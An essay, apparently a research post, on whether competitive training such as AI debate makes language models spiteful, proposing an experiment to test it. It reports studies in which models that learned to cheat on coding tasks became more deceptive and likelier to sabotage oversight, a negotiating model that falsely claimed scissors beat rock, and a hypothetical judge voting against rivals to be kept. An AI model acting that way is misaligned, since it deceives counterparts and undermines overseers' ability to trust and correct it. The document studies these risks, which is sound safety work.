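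Whether a model becomes broadly misaligned also depends on which bad behaviour it learns. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment in models that a grader had rewarded for bad advice. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In another test, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A critic's bad habits may be just as easy to suppress, although nobody has tried this after debate training.

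### What debating does to people

Human debating competitions are a natural experiment because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2019), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed debaters at tournaments in Munich and Rotterdam. Teams learned the topic and their side 15 minutes before each debate. Just before the debate began, the debaters estimated whether various factual claims were true, divided money between two charities, and predicted how well the proposing side would do in the other rooms debating the same motion. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning €30, so they had a reason to report their real beliefs.

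In those 15 minutes, the debaters had begun to persuade themselves. Debaters proposing the motion were about a fifth of a standard deviation more inclined than their opponents to believe facts that supported it. They gave about €0.32 more to a charity aligned with the motion and €0.24 less to the other. They also rated the proposing side's chance of winning most of the other debates about 4.5 percentage points higher. Hearing the other side did not make the two groups' views converge. About half of the shift in beliefs came from debaters thinking of more arguments for their own side than against it.

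The analogy with AI is limited. The surveys measured debaters' beliefs about the topic but not their feelings about opponents. Those beliefs shifted before anyone had won or lost, so preparing a one-sided case was enough to cause the change. A consultant with no opponent also prepares a one-sided case, so removing the opponent would not remove this effect. Biases towards particular positions might also cancel out in self-play, because one set of weights argues many different sides. Any lasting effect would more likely come from what all the roles share, such as trying to convince a judge.

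Models may not persuade themselves of the side they are assigned. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they already held, so being assigned a side apparently does not make up for not believing it.

### Why ranking players rewards harm

The way organisers choose a winner can reward players for harming each other, even in a game whose payoffs are not opposed. Caspar Oesterheld explains the problem in *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Suppose many programs play a cooperative game against each other, and the one with the most points wins a prize. One program has 300 points and its closest rival has 310. In their last game, the first can secretly take 100 points from the rival by losing 1 point itself. A program that cared only about points would refuse, but one that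 wants the prize will accept because, leaving aside any other points from the last game, it finishes with 299 and its rival with about 210.

Ranking players makes any two-player game fully zero-sum. With many players, harming a random opponent is less useful, because that opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But two clear favourites who recognise each other still have the same incentive to harm each other.

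Oesterheld proposes dividing the players into two groups. Everyone in group A plays everyone in group B, but the organisers rank each group separately. No player then competes for a place with anyone it meets in a game, so it gains nothing by harming an opponent. The drawback is that the games reveal less about each player, because each faces only about half as many opponents. Outsiders could also bring the problem back by publishing a combined ranking that people care about.

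Developers who adopt a protocol with shared rewards could undo its benefits by keeping only the models that outscore their opponents. *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (2025) illustrates a related risk. It trains models through pairwise contests that other models judge. A model's reputation rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and determines how much its votes count. If a developer used reputation to decide which models to keep, a judge could improve its own chances of being kept by voting against a close rival. Oesterheld notes that academic reviewers face the same incentive when they compete with the authors they assess.

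Splitting the players would not change standard debate, because each debater's score already depends on the other's loss. It would be useful in market making or a proposer-critic game, where the players' payoffs are not fully opposed.

### Reducing spite without making models easy to exploit

One remedy Macé and colleagues propose is to select models on absolute instead of relative performance. They also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others, searching for situations that provoke spite and penalising it there, and filtering vengeful behaviour out of the human examples that models imitate. They say developers could also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities, except where this would interfere with a safety method such as debate.

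Macé and colleagues think the main way reducing spite could backfire is that other agents may offer an AI worse deals if they think it is less willing to fight. They expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already decided how to act. They also expect reducing spite to matter most when developers have failed to give an AI the right goals, and a weaker bargaining position for such an AI is less of a loss to people. On balance, they consider reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

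Experiments with language models suggest that exploitation is a real risk. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a game in which two players divide ten coins. In each round, each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and the players have to talk to find out who values the coins more. If the player who values them more always takes all ten, both players average about 50 points a round.

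| First player's training | Second player's training | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total | Both players' total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Both players' total | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocity | Reciprocity | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocity | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on their own reward learned to demand every coin because coins were worth points, not out of spite. The game was not zero-sum, and training compared each player's results only with its own results in similar games, so neither opposed payoffs nor ranking against the opponent caused this greed. Rock-paper-scissors decided which player valued the coins more, and one model trained against a fixed opponent even learned to claim that scissors beat rock. Removing opposed payoffs is therefore not enough to make a model considerate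 or honest.

Models trained on the pair's total reward cooperated well with each other but lost badly to greedy ones. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes earlier work that also found ethical constraints could make models easier to exploit. Training models to cooperate with cooperative players and punish greedy ones protected them better, although two of the eight training runs in Piche and colleagues' experiments still produced greedy models. A critic in a gentler debate protocol needs similar firmness, because one that has learned only to be agreeable will let a bad solution pass.

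### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study seems to have trained the same model under different debate protocols and then measured how it treated other agents. Kenton and colleagues came closest by training copies of one model with and without a critic, but they measured accuracy, reward and the judge's performance. Google could test how those models behave outside debate without further training. Any difference would be hard to attribute to the critic, though, because the training runs also differed in other ways, such as the learning rate.

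A better experiment would change only the critic's reward. One version would reward the critic whenever the judge rejected the solution, and a second would reward it whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, which developers can check in mathematics. Both critics would have to persuade the same judge, but only the first would be rewarded simply for making the solver lose. Kenton and colleagues have shown that a model can learn from the second kind of reward, though slowly. A third version with no critic would isolate the effect of seeking the judge's approval.

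The problems, length limits and amount of training should be the same in every version. Experimenters should also repeat the comparison with separate weights for the solver and the critic, to find out whether discarding the critic removes its bad habits. They would then test the models without a judge or a reward:

| Possible effect | Test | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at attack | Review proofs and programs with planted errors | The model finds more of the errors |
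| Habit of discrediting | Review correct work, first in mathematics and then in less similar settings | The model makes more false accusations or invents quotations |
| Preference for others' loss | Choose whether to pay to reduce another agent's points | The model pays when it has nothing to gain |

Economists already have tests for the third effect. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could spend up to £0.40 of their own money to reduce someone else's bonus, knowing that nobody would benefit. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models similar choices, and some would give up points to reduce a peer's. In one case, a model could take 5 points and give its peer 7, or take 4 and give its peer 1. The second option leaves both with fewer points but puts the model ahead, so a wish to win could explain choosing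 it as well as spite could.

A cleaner test would offer the model a choice between 10 points for itself and 3 for the other agent, or 7 and 1. The second option gives the model fewer points and narrows its lead from 7 to 6, so neither greed nor competitiveness would explain choosing it. The experimenters should also vary how the other agent has behaved. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses a game in which a model gives its partner 50 points, gets nothing back, and may then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. A model that does this only after getting nothing back may be vengeful or may be trying to deter the partner from doing it again, and telling the model that the two will never meet again would help to separate these motives. A model that does it after being treated generously has a more general desire to harm others.

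Detecting small effects would take a lot of data. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 2% rate of false accusations from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 reviews for each version. The experimenters would also need to repeat the training several times, because reviews by one trained model are not independent evidence about a protocol.

If the critic that is rewarded when the solver loses makes more false accusations than the other critic, and also does so outside mathematics, developers would have good reason to accept some loss of accuracy for a less competitive protocol. If both critics make the same number of false accusations, but more than a model trained without a critic, the more likely cause is that they learned to criticise persuasively, and changing the rewards alone would not help. Retraining the models on a few hundred harmless examples and repeating the tests would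 then show how easily developers could correct the problem.
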